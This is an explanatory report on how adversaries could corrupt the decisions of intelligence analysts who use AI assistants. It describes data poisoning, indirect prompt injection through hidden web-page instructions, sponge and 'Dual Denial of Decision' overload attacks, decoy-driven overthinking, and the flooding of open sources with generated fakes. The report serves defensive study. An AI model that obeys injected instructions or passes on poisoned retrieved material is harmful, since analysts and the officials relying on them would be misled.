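# Attacks on the decisions of intelligence analysts who work with generative AI

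## Analysts, AI assistants and what an attacker wants

Intelligence analysts turn scattered reports into judgements on which other people act. Many work for governments and armed forces, and write for ministers, diplomats, commanders and police. Over the past few years, analysts have begun to use generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, to help them read, sort, translate and draft. An adversary who wants the analysts' readers to make bad decisions has always been able to lie to the analysts. Generative AI gives the adversary new places to insert false information, and new ways to slow analysts down or make them distrust what is true.

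### From raw reporting to a judgement

*AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pseudonym Martin, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or watch its missile sites in person, so they delegate the collection of information to a service that recruits human sources, takes satellite photographs and intercepts messages. They also delegate the interpretation of that information, which is the analyst's job. According to OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, CIA officers combine snippets from spies and covert tools into an overall assessment of a question that matters to policymakers.

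The snippets rarely settle the question. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, quotes Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, as saying "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence," and describes the usual material as incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory.

An invented example makes the work concrete. A minister wants to know whether a foreign army's 9th Brigade has left its garrison for a disputed border 200 kilometres away. The analyst has:

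- a satellite photograph, three days old, in which the brigade's vehicle park is half empty;
- an intercepted call in which a supply officer orders fuel for a depot near the border;
- a message from a human source, usually reliable, who heard from a relative that the soldiers are on leave;
- several dozen social media posts, many of which share one undated video of armoured vehicles on a train.

She first defines the question, since "moved" could mean the whole brigade or a single battalion. To weigh each item, she asks whether the source saw the event or only heard about it, whether anyone gains if she believes it, and whether it has the same origin as another report. Thirty posts of one video count as one piece of evidence, which is weak until she can date the video.

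Next she lists the possible explanations: the brigade has gone to the border, it has gone on exercise, half its vehicles are under repair, or somebody has staged a movement for satellites to photograph. The half-empty vehicle park fits all of these, so it does little to help her choose between them. The fuel order fits two of them well. A field hospital near the depot would fit a move to the border much better than the other explanations, so she asks for a new photograph of that area.

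Her draft might read: "The 9th Brigade has probably moved most of its armour towards the border. We have moderate confidence in this judgement." "Probably" expresses how likely the event is, while the confidence level describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. US analytic standards keep the two separate. Colleagues and editors review the draft before it reaches the minister. The methods and standards for weighing sources, testing hypotheses and stating confidence are called analytic tradecraft.

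The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the analyst's alternative hypotheses and weighing of source bias are usually left out of the finished document. A minister who reads those two sentences about the brigade cannot tell whether the judgement rests on the intercept or on the video. If the video was planted, the analyst and her reviewers are the last people with a fair chance of noticing.

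### What AI assistants do in this work

An AI assistant here means a generative AI system that an analyst uses to search, summarise, translate or draft. The simplest uses come early in the workflow. A paper from the Aspen Institute (2024) describes the CIA's use of AI to triage, translate and transcribe incoming material, and gives the agency's OSIRIS platform as an example. OSIRIS is a chatbot for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news, social media and commercial imagery. Analysts use tools like it to sort global data, assemble datasets and spot what is missing from public disclosures, according to *AI+Intelligence Summit*, an account of an April 2026 conference held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington policy organisation. In the brigade case, an assistant could translate the posts, transcribe the call, pick out the ten relevant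 items from several thousand and draft a first paragraph.

An assistant needs more than its model's training to answer a question about last week's events, so it uses retrieval. The software turns the analyst's question into a search of the web or an internal collection, picks the passages that match best and gives them to the model with the question. The model then bases its answer on those passages, so it cannot draw on documents the search missed and may draw on ones the search picked by mistake. The analyst often reads the answer and perhaps a list of links, and she may open one or two.

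The CIA plans to go much further. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, told the SCSP conference on April 9, 2026 that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysis platforms. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), these tools would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and flag trends for people to review. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that they would be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis said that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, and the agency would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025.

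The reasons officials give are mostly about volume, speed and rivals:

- The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its new AI memorandum speaks of "surging demand" from the people who do national security work.
- Lakshmi Raman, who directed the CIA's Office of Artificial Intelligence, called AI a "strategic necessity" because adversaries had seen its value and were moving quickly, in a speech that Vanderbilt University reported in *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025). Ellis's version, a year later, was the need to keep an intelligence lead over China.
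- A brigadier on the intelligence staff of US Indo-Pacific Command told the SCSP conference that failing to adopt AI is riskier than adopting it. His command can field tools such as ChatDIA in as little as three months.
- Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, writes as a former senior CIA analyst and warns that without change the intelligence agencies may find themselves obsolete.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said openly that the agency will accept some risk to adopt new technology sooner. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," he said on June 30, 2026, as quoted by DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. He was speaking at a summit run by Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company (Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*).

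These statements come from officials arguing for adoption. They show what the agencies intend and roughly what the tools are for, but they include no figures for how often an assistant is wrong or how often an analyst notices. Those two rates determine how much an attacker can achieve.

### What the agencies keep for people

Ellis said in his speech that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that people would remain part of the process, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that they would go on making the important decisions. At the same conference, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued for letting analysts experiment widely with AI while keeping its unrefined output away from policymakers.

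In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must review or approve what the AI system produces before anyone uses it. This is narrower than a human-AI team, in which one or more people and an AI system contribute to the same task and depend on each other's work. An analyst who asks an assistant for translations, challenges its draft and gives it new documents is part of a team. If she must also approve the result, she is a human in the loop as well. An editor who only approves finished AI text is in the loop but hardly part of a team.

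The line is less clear in practice than in the speech. Ellis also announced that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, but accounts of the report conflict. SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted". The Decoder, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous", and Semafor says the AI wrote it without human involvement. None reports whether a person checked it before anyone relied on it, so the accounts don't settle whether there was a human in the loop.

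Federal policy does not settle the matter either. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It holds commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but no clause requires a person to review an AI-written analysis. Stricter rules may exist elsewhere, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex and for a governance policy due by early September 2026. Standard test methods, baseline security practices and a training curriculum on the capabilities and limits of AI were due a month later.

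Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum revokes certain restrictions from the Biden administration. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, is harsher, saying the text pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law (EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)). They disagree mainly about what the state may do with AI. The memorandum also addresses part of a separate problem, the risk that a hostile state could turn the same tools against their users. It requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system their people depend on.

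That protects the machine, but a forged local news site about the 9th Brigade does not disable anything or modify any software. The assistant finds, reads and summarises the site as intended.

### Where an attacker can get in

The easiest way for an attacker to reach an analyst is to plant false material in her sources. The foreign army can post old videos of trains under new dates, set up a fake local paper, or have a real officer say something false on a phone line that he expects others to tap. This kind of deception is far older than computers, but generative AI makes each extra item easier to produce, and retrieval can bring a page that no analyst would have opened into the answer she reads.

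**The model and its data.** In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data, or in the collection it retrieves from, to change its output. This overlaps with ordinary deception, since one forged article can fool both a human reader and an assistant. But an attacker can also write a page just for the search software, filling it with phrases an analyst would type, without needing it to convince a person. Ellis and the memorandum both recommend that agencies buy from several AI vendors. That protects against the failure of one vendor's model, but does less against a forged page that every vendor's assistant retrieves.

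An attacker can make the assistant's answer wrong even when the sources are sound and the model is unaltered. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an attacker might add a line to a web page about rail timetables, invisible to human readers, instructing any AI system to leave out reports of military trains. Someone with access to the software between the model and the screen could change the answer directly.

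**The analyst.** An attacker can also target the analyst herself. He can send her more material than she can read, have supposed colleagues press her for an answer, or spread rumours that her best human source is a fraud. Cognitive load and automation bias make such attacks worthwhile. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on attention and working memory, and as it rises, the analyst has less of both left for checking. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice with too little checking. Speakers at the SCSP conference called it a significant concern, because an assistant sounds just as confident after someone has poisoned its data. How strong the bias is among people who review AI output is an empirical question. Shawn Chenoweth, a speaker who works on such questions at the US National Security Council, said adversaries also inject uncertainty into decision-making so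 that the United States loses the will to act.

A single attack can pass through several of these points. The hidden line in the rail timetable enters through a source, changes the AI's output and succeeds only if the analyst accepts that output.

An attacker also benefits from knowing what the analyst is looking for. In November 2026 the press reported a breach of an unclassified system that the CIA and other US agencies use to analyse open-source intelligence. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026) explains that classified networks generally have no internet connection, but analysts who work with public material need one. An official said that critical capabilities and classified systems were not disrupted. Yet security specialists in IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) say that analysts' searches can reveal which governments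 and military developments they are following, and where their blind spots are. The attackers' identity and exact method remain unclear. The press accounts describe exposed information and do not mention altered information, so the breach is evidence about reconnaissance. Still, an army that knew an analyst was searching for the 9th Brigade's railway station would know which station to write false reports about.

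### What each kind of attack does to the team's accuracy

A small formula helps to keep the attacker's aims apart. Suppose that an analyst and her assistant work through many questions with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether a given unit has moved. Three shares describe them:

- *a*, the AI accuracy, is the share of questions on which the assistant's answer is right.
- *u*, the wrongful override rate, is the share of the assistant's right answers on which the analyst ends up wrong.
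- *c*, the catch rate, is the share of the assistant's wrong answers on which the analyst still ends up right.

The team can reach a right answer by two routes. Either the assistant is right and the analyst does not spoil it, or the assistant is wrong and the analyst catches the error. The team's accuracy *T* is the sum of the two:

T = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

An attacker can lower *a* by misleading the assistant, or raise *u* by confusing the analyst so that she throws out good information. Overloading the analyst lowers *c* because she has less time and attention for each check. It also delays her answer, which the formula does not account for. The figures below are invented.

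| Situation | a | u | c | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Overloaded analyst | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.875 |
| Misled assistant | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.815 |
| Both together | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.725 |
| Confused analyst | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.770 |

In the first row, the assistant is right 90 times in 100. The analyst changes 5% of those right answers to wrong ones, which leaves an accuracy of 0.855. She also corrects half of the 10 wrong answers, which adds 0.05. Her review raises accuracy only slightly, from the assistant's own 0.90 to 0.905.

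Overloading alone causes a loss of 0.03, and misleading alone a loss of 0.09. Together they cause a loss of 0.18, which is 50% more than the sum of the separate losses. The extra 0.06 is the drop in *a* (0.20) multiplied by the drop in *c* (0.30). It arises because the analyst receives more wrong answers while catching a smaller share of them. This gives an attacker a reason to target the AI assistant and the analyst at once, as in a Dual Denial of Decision attack, which aims to exhaust the capacity of both to decide.

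In the last row, raising *u* by 0.15 does more damage than either of the other two single attacks, although the assistant works normally. With *a* at 0.90, nine answers in ten are right and could be wrongly overridden, while only one in ten is wrong and could be caught. A one-point rise in *u* therefore does nine times as much damage as a one-point fall in *c*. Making people distrust the assistant helps an attacker more when the assistant is more accurate.

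Human review improves on the assistant alone only when the errors it catches outnumber the right answers it spoils, which happens when (1 − a)c is greater than au. In the first row, the two sides are 0.050 and 0.045. This margin is so small that overloading is enough to reverse it, leaving the team at 0.875, worse than the assistant alone. An analyst who accepts everything has *u* and *c* both at zero, so *T* equals *a*. If she becomes more suspicious of all the assistant's answers, both rates tend to rise. Whether that helps depends on how good the assistant is and whether she can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

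The formula's simplifications mostly make the defender's position look better than it is. The formula uses the same *c* for every error, but an attacker picks errors that look plausible, so the catch rate is probably lower for planted errors than for ordinary slips. It also ignores time. If the overloaded team in the second row delivers one in five of its answers, right or wrong, too late to use, the minister gets a correct and timely answer to only 70% of her questions. Finally, the formula gives an average. If an analyst answers a thousand questions in a year, an attacker who corrupts one answer lowers *T* by at most 0.001, but that may be all he needs if the question is the one about the 9th Brigade.

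## Overloading and confusing the analyst: Dual Denial of Decision attacks

An analyst who has to check an AI system's doubtful cases can check only a limited number in a day. In *DDoD*, Tag, van Berkel and colleagues (2022) proposed an attack that exploits this limit. They called it Dual Denial of Decision because it aims to exhaust both the machine's computing time and the person's attention. They wrote about human-AI teams in general, and none of their scenarios concerns intelligence analysis.

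### From draining a machine to draining a person

The proposal extends the sponge attack, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2021. In a sponge attack, the attacker sends a machine learning model inputs that need far more arithmetic or memory access than ordinary ones, so each answer takes longer and uses more energy. Most other attacks try to make the model's answer wrong. Models that process language are particularly susceptible to sponge attacks. As Tag and colleagues recount, Shumailov's team increased the response time of Microsoft Azure's translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

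An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a system with requests, and operators defend against it by limiting how many requests each user may send. That limit does not stop a sponge attack, which needs no extra requests. The reader may not notice anything odd either, because invisible characters can make a text hard for a machine to process.

The new step in the DDoD proposal is to lower the AI's confidence without changing its answer. Many AI systems sort items into classes and attach a confidence score to each result. Suppose a system screens satellite images and labels one "armoured vehicles" with a score of 0.95. The system decides any case scoring above 0.80 by itself and refers the rest to an analyst. A DDoD attacker alters the image only until the score drops to, say, 0.55, whereas an attacker who wanted a wrong answer would alter it until the label changed. In the DDoD attack the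 label stays correct, so the AI accuracy *a* is unchanged, but the image now goes to the analyst, and the low score may also bias her decision.

Tag and colleagues focus on teams in which a person makes the final decision, because an organisation can add computers much more easily than trained people.

The two parts of the attack are less closely linked than its name implies. A sponge input uses up computing time and a low-confidence input takes up human time, but an item could easily do one without the other. The proposal leaves open whether anyone can craft an input that affects both the machine and the person while staying hidden from the person.

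### What wears the reviewer down

The human side of the proposal rests on three things that change within minutes or hours:

- **Vigilance** is the ability to keep paying attention. Performance drops significantly over tasks that last 30 to 60 minutes, according to research that Tag and colleagues cite.
- **Cognitive load** has three parts. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the task, extrinsic load from the way the information is presented, and germane load from the effort the person puts into processing it. An attacker can add to any of them. Forty posts that disagree about a brigade's number make the task more complex, and a long unsorted list makes the same posts harder to read. If they also mention railway junctions that the analyst has never heard of, she has to work out the local network before she can judge them.
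- **Acute stress** sharpens attention in short bursts, but it also narrows attention to whatever causes the stress. An analyst who keeps glancing at a growing queue has less attention left for the item in front of her.

The proposal lists four measurable signs of a successful attack: worse decisions, slower responses, strained attention and more misclassified items. In the formula for team accuracy, worse decisions appear as a lower catch rate *c* or a higher wrongful override rate *u*. An analyst who sees a stream of low scores may also misjudge how much to trust the system, and keep relying on it after it has become unreliable or stop using it while it is still mostly right.

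In one scenario, automated airport gates compare travellers' faces with their passports and refer doubtful cases to an officer. The cameras also record the background, so an attacker could disrupt the face recognition by buying or hijacking the advertising screens behind the travellers and showing certain patterns on them. Even if nobody carried a forged passport, the gates would then send large numbers of people to the officers' desks, and staff would have to leave other sensitive areas to deal with them.

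Another scenario is an emergency loan programme after a natural disaster. Software approves the clear applications and passes the uncertain ones to experts. The attacker fills applications with risk-related keywords so that the software flags more of them. People who urgently need money then wait behind cases that the attacker deliberately made uncertain.

These are thought experiments. Tag and colleagues report no experiments on systems or reviewers, and the first question on their list for future research is how vulnerable human-AI teams are to such attacks. Other researchers had tested sponge inputs on machines and measured the decline of vigilance in people. Tag and colleagues propose a plausible way for the first to lead to the second, but this link still needs to be tested.

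### How a few more referrals become a backlog

In a hypothetical example, a system screens 1,000 items a day and refers 5% of them to an analyst, who needs 6 minutes for each. Those 50 items take her 5 hours, which fits within an 8-hour day. If an attacker raises the referral rate to 15%, she gets 150 items, or 15 hours of work. She falls 7 hours further behind each day and has a 35-hour backlog after five days. A flood of generated articles and posts that raised the daily volume to 3,000 items would also send her 150 items at the original 5% rate, without changing any confidence scores.

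The analyst can keep the backlog from growing in two ways. She could finish all 150 items by cutting each review from 6 minutes to 3.2, but she would then probably catch fewer errors. Or she could keep to 6 minutes and leave 70 items unread. The attacker gains whether the result is delay, a lower catch rate or a gap in coverage, but he can't choose which.

He also gains well before the referrals exceed her capacity, which is 80 items a day, or 8%. Queueing theory has a standard result for a simple case, in which items arrive at random moments, review times follow an exponential distribution, and one person handles the items in order. The average time from referral to decision is then

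W = s / (1 − ρ)

where *s* is the average review time and *ρ* is the share of the analyst's working day that the referrals fill.

| Referral rate | Referrals a day | Share of the day filled (ρ) | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0.625 | 16 minutes |
| 6% | 60 | 0.750 | 24 minutes |
| 7% | 70 | 0.875 | 48 minutes |
| 7.5% | 75 | 0.938 | 96 minutes |
| 7.9% | 79 | 0.988 | 8 hours |

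Delay climbs so steeply because items arrive unevenly. A queue forms in a busy half hour, and the analyst needs spare time afterwards to clear it, because she cannot save idle minutes from quieter periods. At a referral rate of 5% she has three spare hours a day, but at 7.9% she has six minutes. The waits in the table are long-run averages, and the one in the last row would take months to build up. The step from 5% to 7.5% is more useful to an attacker because it takes only 25 extra referrals a day and makes the average wait six times as long, while the analyst's daily totals still look manageable.

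### When the machine writes prose

An AI assistant that drafts text may show no score and may have no threshold that triggers human review. *Hiring a Hackable Colleague* (Lievisse Adriaanse, 2024) tries to apply the DDoD idea to this kind of system. It is a master's thesis on attacks against AI in intelligence, based on published literature, so its account of how analysts would react is an argument rather than a finding.

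The thesis suggests that lower confidence would show up in the assistant's wording. In its example, an assistant should be 85% confident that Russia is developing nuclear weapons in space, but an attack lowers this to 51%. The assistant then writes that the evidence is divided, rather than that it points to a high likelihood. Hedged sentences are normal in intelligence writing, so the analyst has little reason to suspect anything. The hedged wording can raise *u* in two ways. She may pass a vague judgement on to the minister. Or, if she has good reason to be more certain, she may decide that the assistant is poor and start to ignore it, even when it is right.

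This depends on the thesis's assumption that an assistant's wording follows its internal confidence closely enough for an attacker to control one through the other. Lievisse Adriaanse also writes that Tag and colleagues "discovered" that the attack can mislead people, when they had only proposed it. The thesis's argument about human review is stronger. Someone checking an automatic reading of a number plate can usually see the right answer, but an analyst checking an assessment of another government's intentions has no such answer to compare it with, so human review gives less protection there.

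The machine half of the attack has better evidence behind it. Many current assistants run on reasoning models, which generate long reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Longer reasoning makes the answer slower and more expensive. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed decoy problems in material that such models retrieve, such as web pages. The models worked on the decoys and still answered the user's question correctly. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, they generated up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). Coding agents generated up to 17 times as many.

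If response time grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning, 20 seconds becomes about 15 minutes when the reasoning is 46 times as long. The user sees a correct answer and probably blames a slow connection. Kumar and colleagues found that existing defences were largely ineffective or made the models worse at their tasks. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes other ways to cause the same result, including triggers that an attacker plants in the model and inputs that keep it from stopping normally.

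For an analyst, this is a modern sponge attack. It slows her down, but it does not lower the assistant's confidence or send her extra cases. The experiments measure the effects on models, not how a waiting analyst would respond. She might drop the follow-up question that would have exposed a mistake, or go back to the original documents, which would take longer but could improve her judgement.

### What security operations centres know about tired reviewers

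Analysts in security operations centres, which watch an organisation's computer networks for intruders, already review a machine's doubtful cases all day. Detection software raises alerts, and the analysts decide which ones to investigate. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues collected alerts from a working centre because most earlier studies had relied on asking analysts.

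*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason.

Even good software produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. If a million events include 100 attacks, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events produces 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. Only about one alert in a hundred is a real attack. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, call this effect a primary driver of alert fatigue, in which analysts overwhelmed by false alerts start to miss real ones.

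Analysts cope by suppressing whole groups of alerts, skimming the list by severity or relying on the tool's severity score. All three habits create blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. The evidence that analysts' judgement worsens over a shift is weaker, and Ndichu and colleagues cite mainly analysts' own impressions.

Laboratory evidence supports this. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study by Dutt and colleagues in which one group trained on simulated alarms of which 52% were real, and another on alarms of which 12% were real. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group trained on the higher share found more of the real threats and made fewer false accusations. If that carries over to working analysts, weeks of harmless referrals could impair their judgment even after the backlog is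 cleared, because they would have learned not to expect real threats.

The idea that an attacker might cause such fatigue deliberately predates the DDoD proposal. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, modelled an attacker who launches many feints so that operators overlook the real attack among them. In their model, the extra alerts come from real but unimportant activity. DDoD adds a method that takes less effort, since the attacker only has to make existing items look doubtful to the machine.

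### Better triage and the attacker's reply

The obvious defence is to rank the alerts better, so that the analyst spends her limited time on the right ones. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a ranking method on eight sets of alerts. It gives an alert a higher score if:

- the rule behind it has a high severity level;
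- many alerts hit the same machine or user within a short time;
- those alerts are of many different types;
- alerts of this type are rare;
- the alerts do not recur at regular intervals, as those from routine software tasks do.

Their measure can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Ranking by severity alone scored 0.72 on average, and the combined method scored 0.92. Improving the detection rules, before any alerts are ranked, also helps. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports that better-designed rules reduced the workload at one centre while keeping its coverage.

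With a lower normal referral rate, an attacker has to create more items to fill the analyst's day. In the referral example, suppose that better triage lowers the rate from 5% to 3%. The analyst then normally has 30 items a day, and an attacker has to add 50 rather than the 30 needed before. She also decides each item sooner in normal times.

But attackers can also target the ranking itself. Someone who knows the five signals could stage a burst of varied, unusual activity on an unimportant machine to push it to the top of the list, while carrying out the real attack slowly elsewhere. The 0.92 comes from fixed sets of recorded alerts, so it does not show how well the method would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Ndichu and colleagues found that the field has a persistent gap in research on robustness against adversaries.

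Analysts' own fixes can also help an attacker later. When a rule raises too many false alarms, someone usually adds an exclusion, which prevents alerts in a particular circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules and found that its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. An intruder without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that refer to a file's name or location.

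Those exclusions can be useful to an intruder even if nobody planned them, but a patient attacker could also try to provoke one. The foreign army in the earlier example might stage false reports of military trains at one station, week after week, until the analyst filters that station out. The army could then move the 9th Brigade through that station.

A more sophisticated defence replaces the fixed confidence threshold with a learned rule. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) develops this approach, in which the system learns both to make predictions and to recognise which cases an expert would handle better. The system keeps a doubtful case if the available expert tends to get such cases wrong. This should use people's time better than a threshold that stays the same whoever is on duty.

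Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked the deferral rule of a system that sorted images from CIFAR-100, a standard collection with 100 categories. The system could pass each image to one of three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on the categories it knew, and one expert knew only a few. The attack made small changes to the images so that the rule chose the wrong decision-maker. The table gives the share of images that the whole system got right.

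| Deferral rule | No attack | Attack that misdirects images | Attack that sends images to the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Hardened | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

The hardened rule, which Montreuil and colleagues designed to withstand such changes, scores 5.8 points lower than the ordinary rule when nobody attacks but 32.6 points higher under the general misdirection attack. By these figures, it does better overall once an attacker has altered more than about 15% of the images. An attacker interested in only one brigade would alter far fewer. The experiment shows that an attacker can send cases to the wrong place, but its experts are simulated and never tire, so it can't show how a surge of cases affects a person.

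Huang and Zhu instead hide some alerts on purpose. If the screen highlights only every second alert, the operator has twice as long for each one she sees. In their model, risk was lowest at a moderate level of deliberate inattention, because more careful inspections made up for some of the missed alerts. A follow-up, *RADAMS* (2021), uses machine learning to decide which categories of alert to make less noticeable as the situation changes. Such a system needs to keep its choices hard to predict, because an attacker who learns which categories are less noticeable knows where to put the real attack.

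Tag and colleagues propose monitoring the analyst as well as the AI. Sensors in the room or on the body could detect high load or stress, and the system could then hold back interruptions or give the analyst more AI support. Increasing AI support needs care, because it gives the AI more of the work when someone may be attacking it. They also suggest mixing in "golden questions", a crowdsourcing practice in which the organisers already know the answers to some items. If an analyst who normally gets nine in ten of these right drops to six in ten during a busy week, her supervisor has a reason to reduce her queue and find out why it grew. At 6 minutes each, five test items a day take half an hour, which she can spare at a referral rate of 5% but not at 7.9%.

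## Flooding public sources with generated material

An attacker who targets open-source intelligence only has to publish many posts, pictures and accounts that resemble the ones the analyst already reads, whereas a Dual Denial of Decision attack requires items crafted to delay a machine's decision.

Analysts can't simply ignore public material, because it is often the first to arrive. In SC Media's *The Flip*, Mary O'Brien, a retired lieutenant general who spent much of her career in US Air Force intelligence, describes an explosion near her base in Kabul in 2014. She used a Twitter feed to find the vehicle, the intersection and early casualty estimates while official channels still had nothing. She now warns that adversaries exploit the openness of such sources.

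### What a flood costs the analyst

In *You Can't Spell PAI Without AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Kelly Ihme of the US Army War College describes two kinds of damage from flooding publicly available information (PAI). The first is the volume of material to process, since a false item takes at least as much work to handle as a true one, and often more. The second is that useful reports are still online but buried among hundreds of distracting ones. Both add to the backlog that referrals from a screening system can cause, but here the attacker adds the items himself.

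Fake accounts make the sorting harder. According to Ihme, AI-generated accounts that pose as open-source analysts, journalists or influencers are often verified on X, whose algorithm then shows their posts to more people. An analyst who follows a few trusted specialists to save time is especially exposed, because a convincing imitation of a specialist passes her first check on a source.

Some campaigns target the people who check claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) mentions Operation Overload, which flooded analysts with requests to debunk false stories. Each request looks like a tip from a concerned reader, and the analyst loses time on it even if she rejects the story.

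Researchers do not yet know how much this harms analysts' judgement. Ihme says there is no peer-reviewed research on where and when AI raises the cognitive load of open-source analysts, and she bases her argument on studies of attention in other repetitive tasks. She also suggests that analysts who see a lot of generated material may become less likely to ask whether an item is generated.

### Fabricated scenes from the fighting with Iran

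During the 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran, both sides released generated or altered footage. In Small Wars Journal, Ihme lists footage of a downed aircraft that Iran had adapted from a video game, fake Iranian clips of missile strikes on Tel Aviv, and AI-generated Israeli videos of protests in Tehran. Some US news outlets referred to AI-generated footage of strikes by B-2 bombers. Some AI platforms also kept describing fakes as real, even when the manipulation was obvious, so a reporter or analyst who checked a fake with an AI assistant could have become more confident that it was real. Ihme does not say who exposed the footage or how long that took.

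Within hours of the US and Israeli strikes of February 28, 2026, AI-generated images showed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. According to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Iran Is Building the Disinformation Architecture of the Future*, the images had millions of views before US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had drafted its first denial. Manipulated satellite imagery also drew a response from the Pentagon. The article doesn't give the time of the denial, but it estimates that a convincing fake generally takes minutes to make and days to verify and rebut.

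Central Command had an unusual advantage because it could ask the ship's crew. An analyst who sees a picture of the 9th Brigade's tanks at a border station has no such source, since the foreign army has no reason to help her.

O'Brien cites Cyabra, a firm she advises, which counted 37,000 generated or manipulated items in the first week of the recent escalation with Iran. They drew 145 million views in total, an average of about 3,900 each. If a few items drew most of the views, as is common online, the typical item had far fewer. An item with few views could still turn up in an analyst's search results.

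In these cases, fabrications misled some news outlets and forced officials to respond, but none of the cases shows that a fabrication led an intelligence service to a wrong judgement.

### When a real picture stops counting

Once fakes are common, a person caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. The same doubt also hurts people who are telling the truth. The Cipher Brief says that during the 2026 fighting, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had to post live video of his hands to prove that he was alive. Detection software can make the problem worse, because it sometimes labels real photographs as fakes.

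A short calculation shows how a flood weakens true evidence even if the analyst never falls for a fake. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the 9th Brigade has moved to the border or stayed at home. If it has moved, there is a 60% chance that somebody posts a genuine picture of it there. Whether or not it has moved, there is also a chance *f* that somebody posts a fake she can't tell from a real one. She then sees a convincing picture with these probabilities:

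- if the brigade has moved: 1 − 0.4(1 − f)
- if it has stayed: f

The first divided by the second tells her how strongly a picture should move her towards "moved". The figures are invented.

| Chance of a convincing fake (f) | Strength of the picture as evidence | Probability that the brigade has moved, given a picture |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.4 | 93% |
| 40% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 52% |

In the last row, the picture is almost worthless as evidence, although she has reasoned correctly throughout. The foreign army has hidden a real movement by making pictures of it easy to fake. If her AI assistant correctly reports the movement from a genuine picture, she may well reject the report, which raises the wrongful override rate *u*. A new satellite photograph would help her more than further pictures from the same anonymous accounts, because the people who post the fakes probably can't alter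 it.

### The Pravda network

Planted pages can mislead an analyst who reads them on the web. They can also reach her AI assistant, which may retrieve them within minutes or run on a model that was trained on them months before she asks her question. Deleting a page or blocking its site stops the retrieval but does not undo the training.

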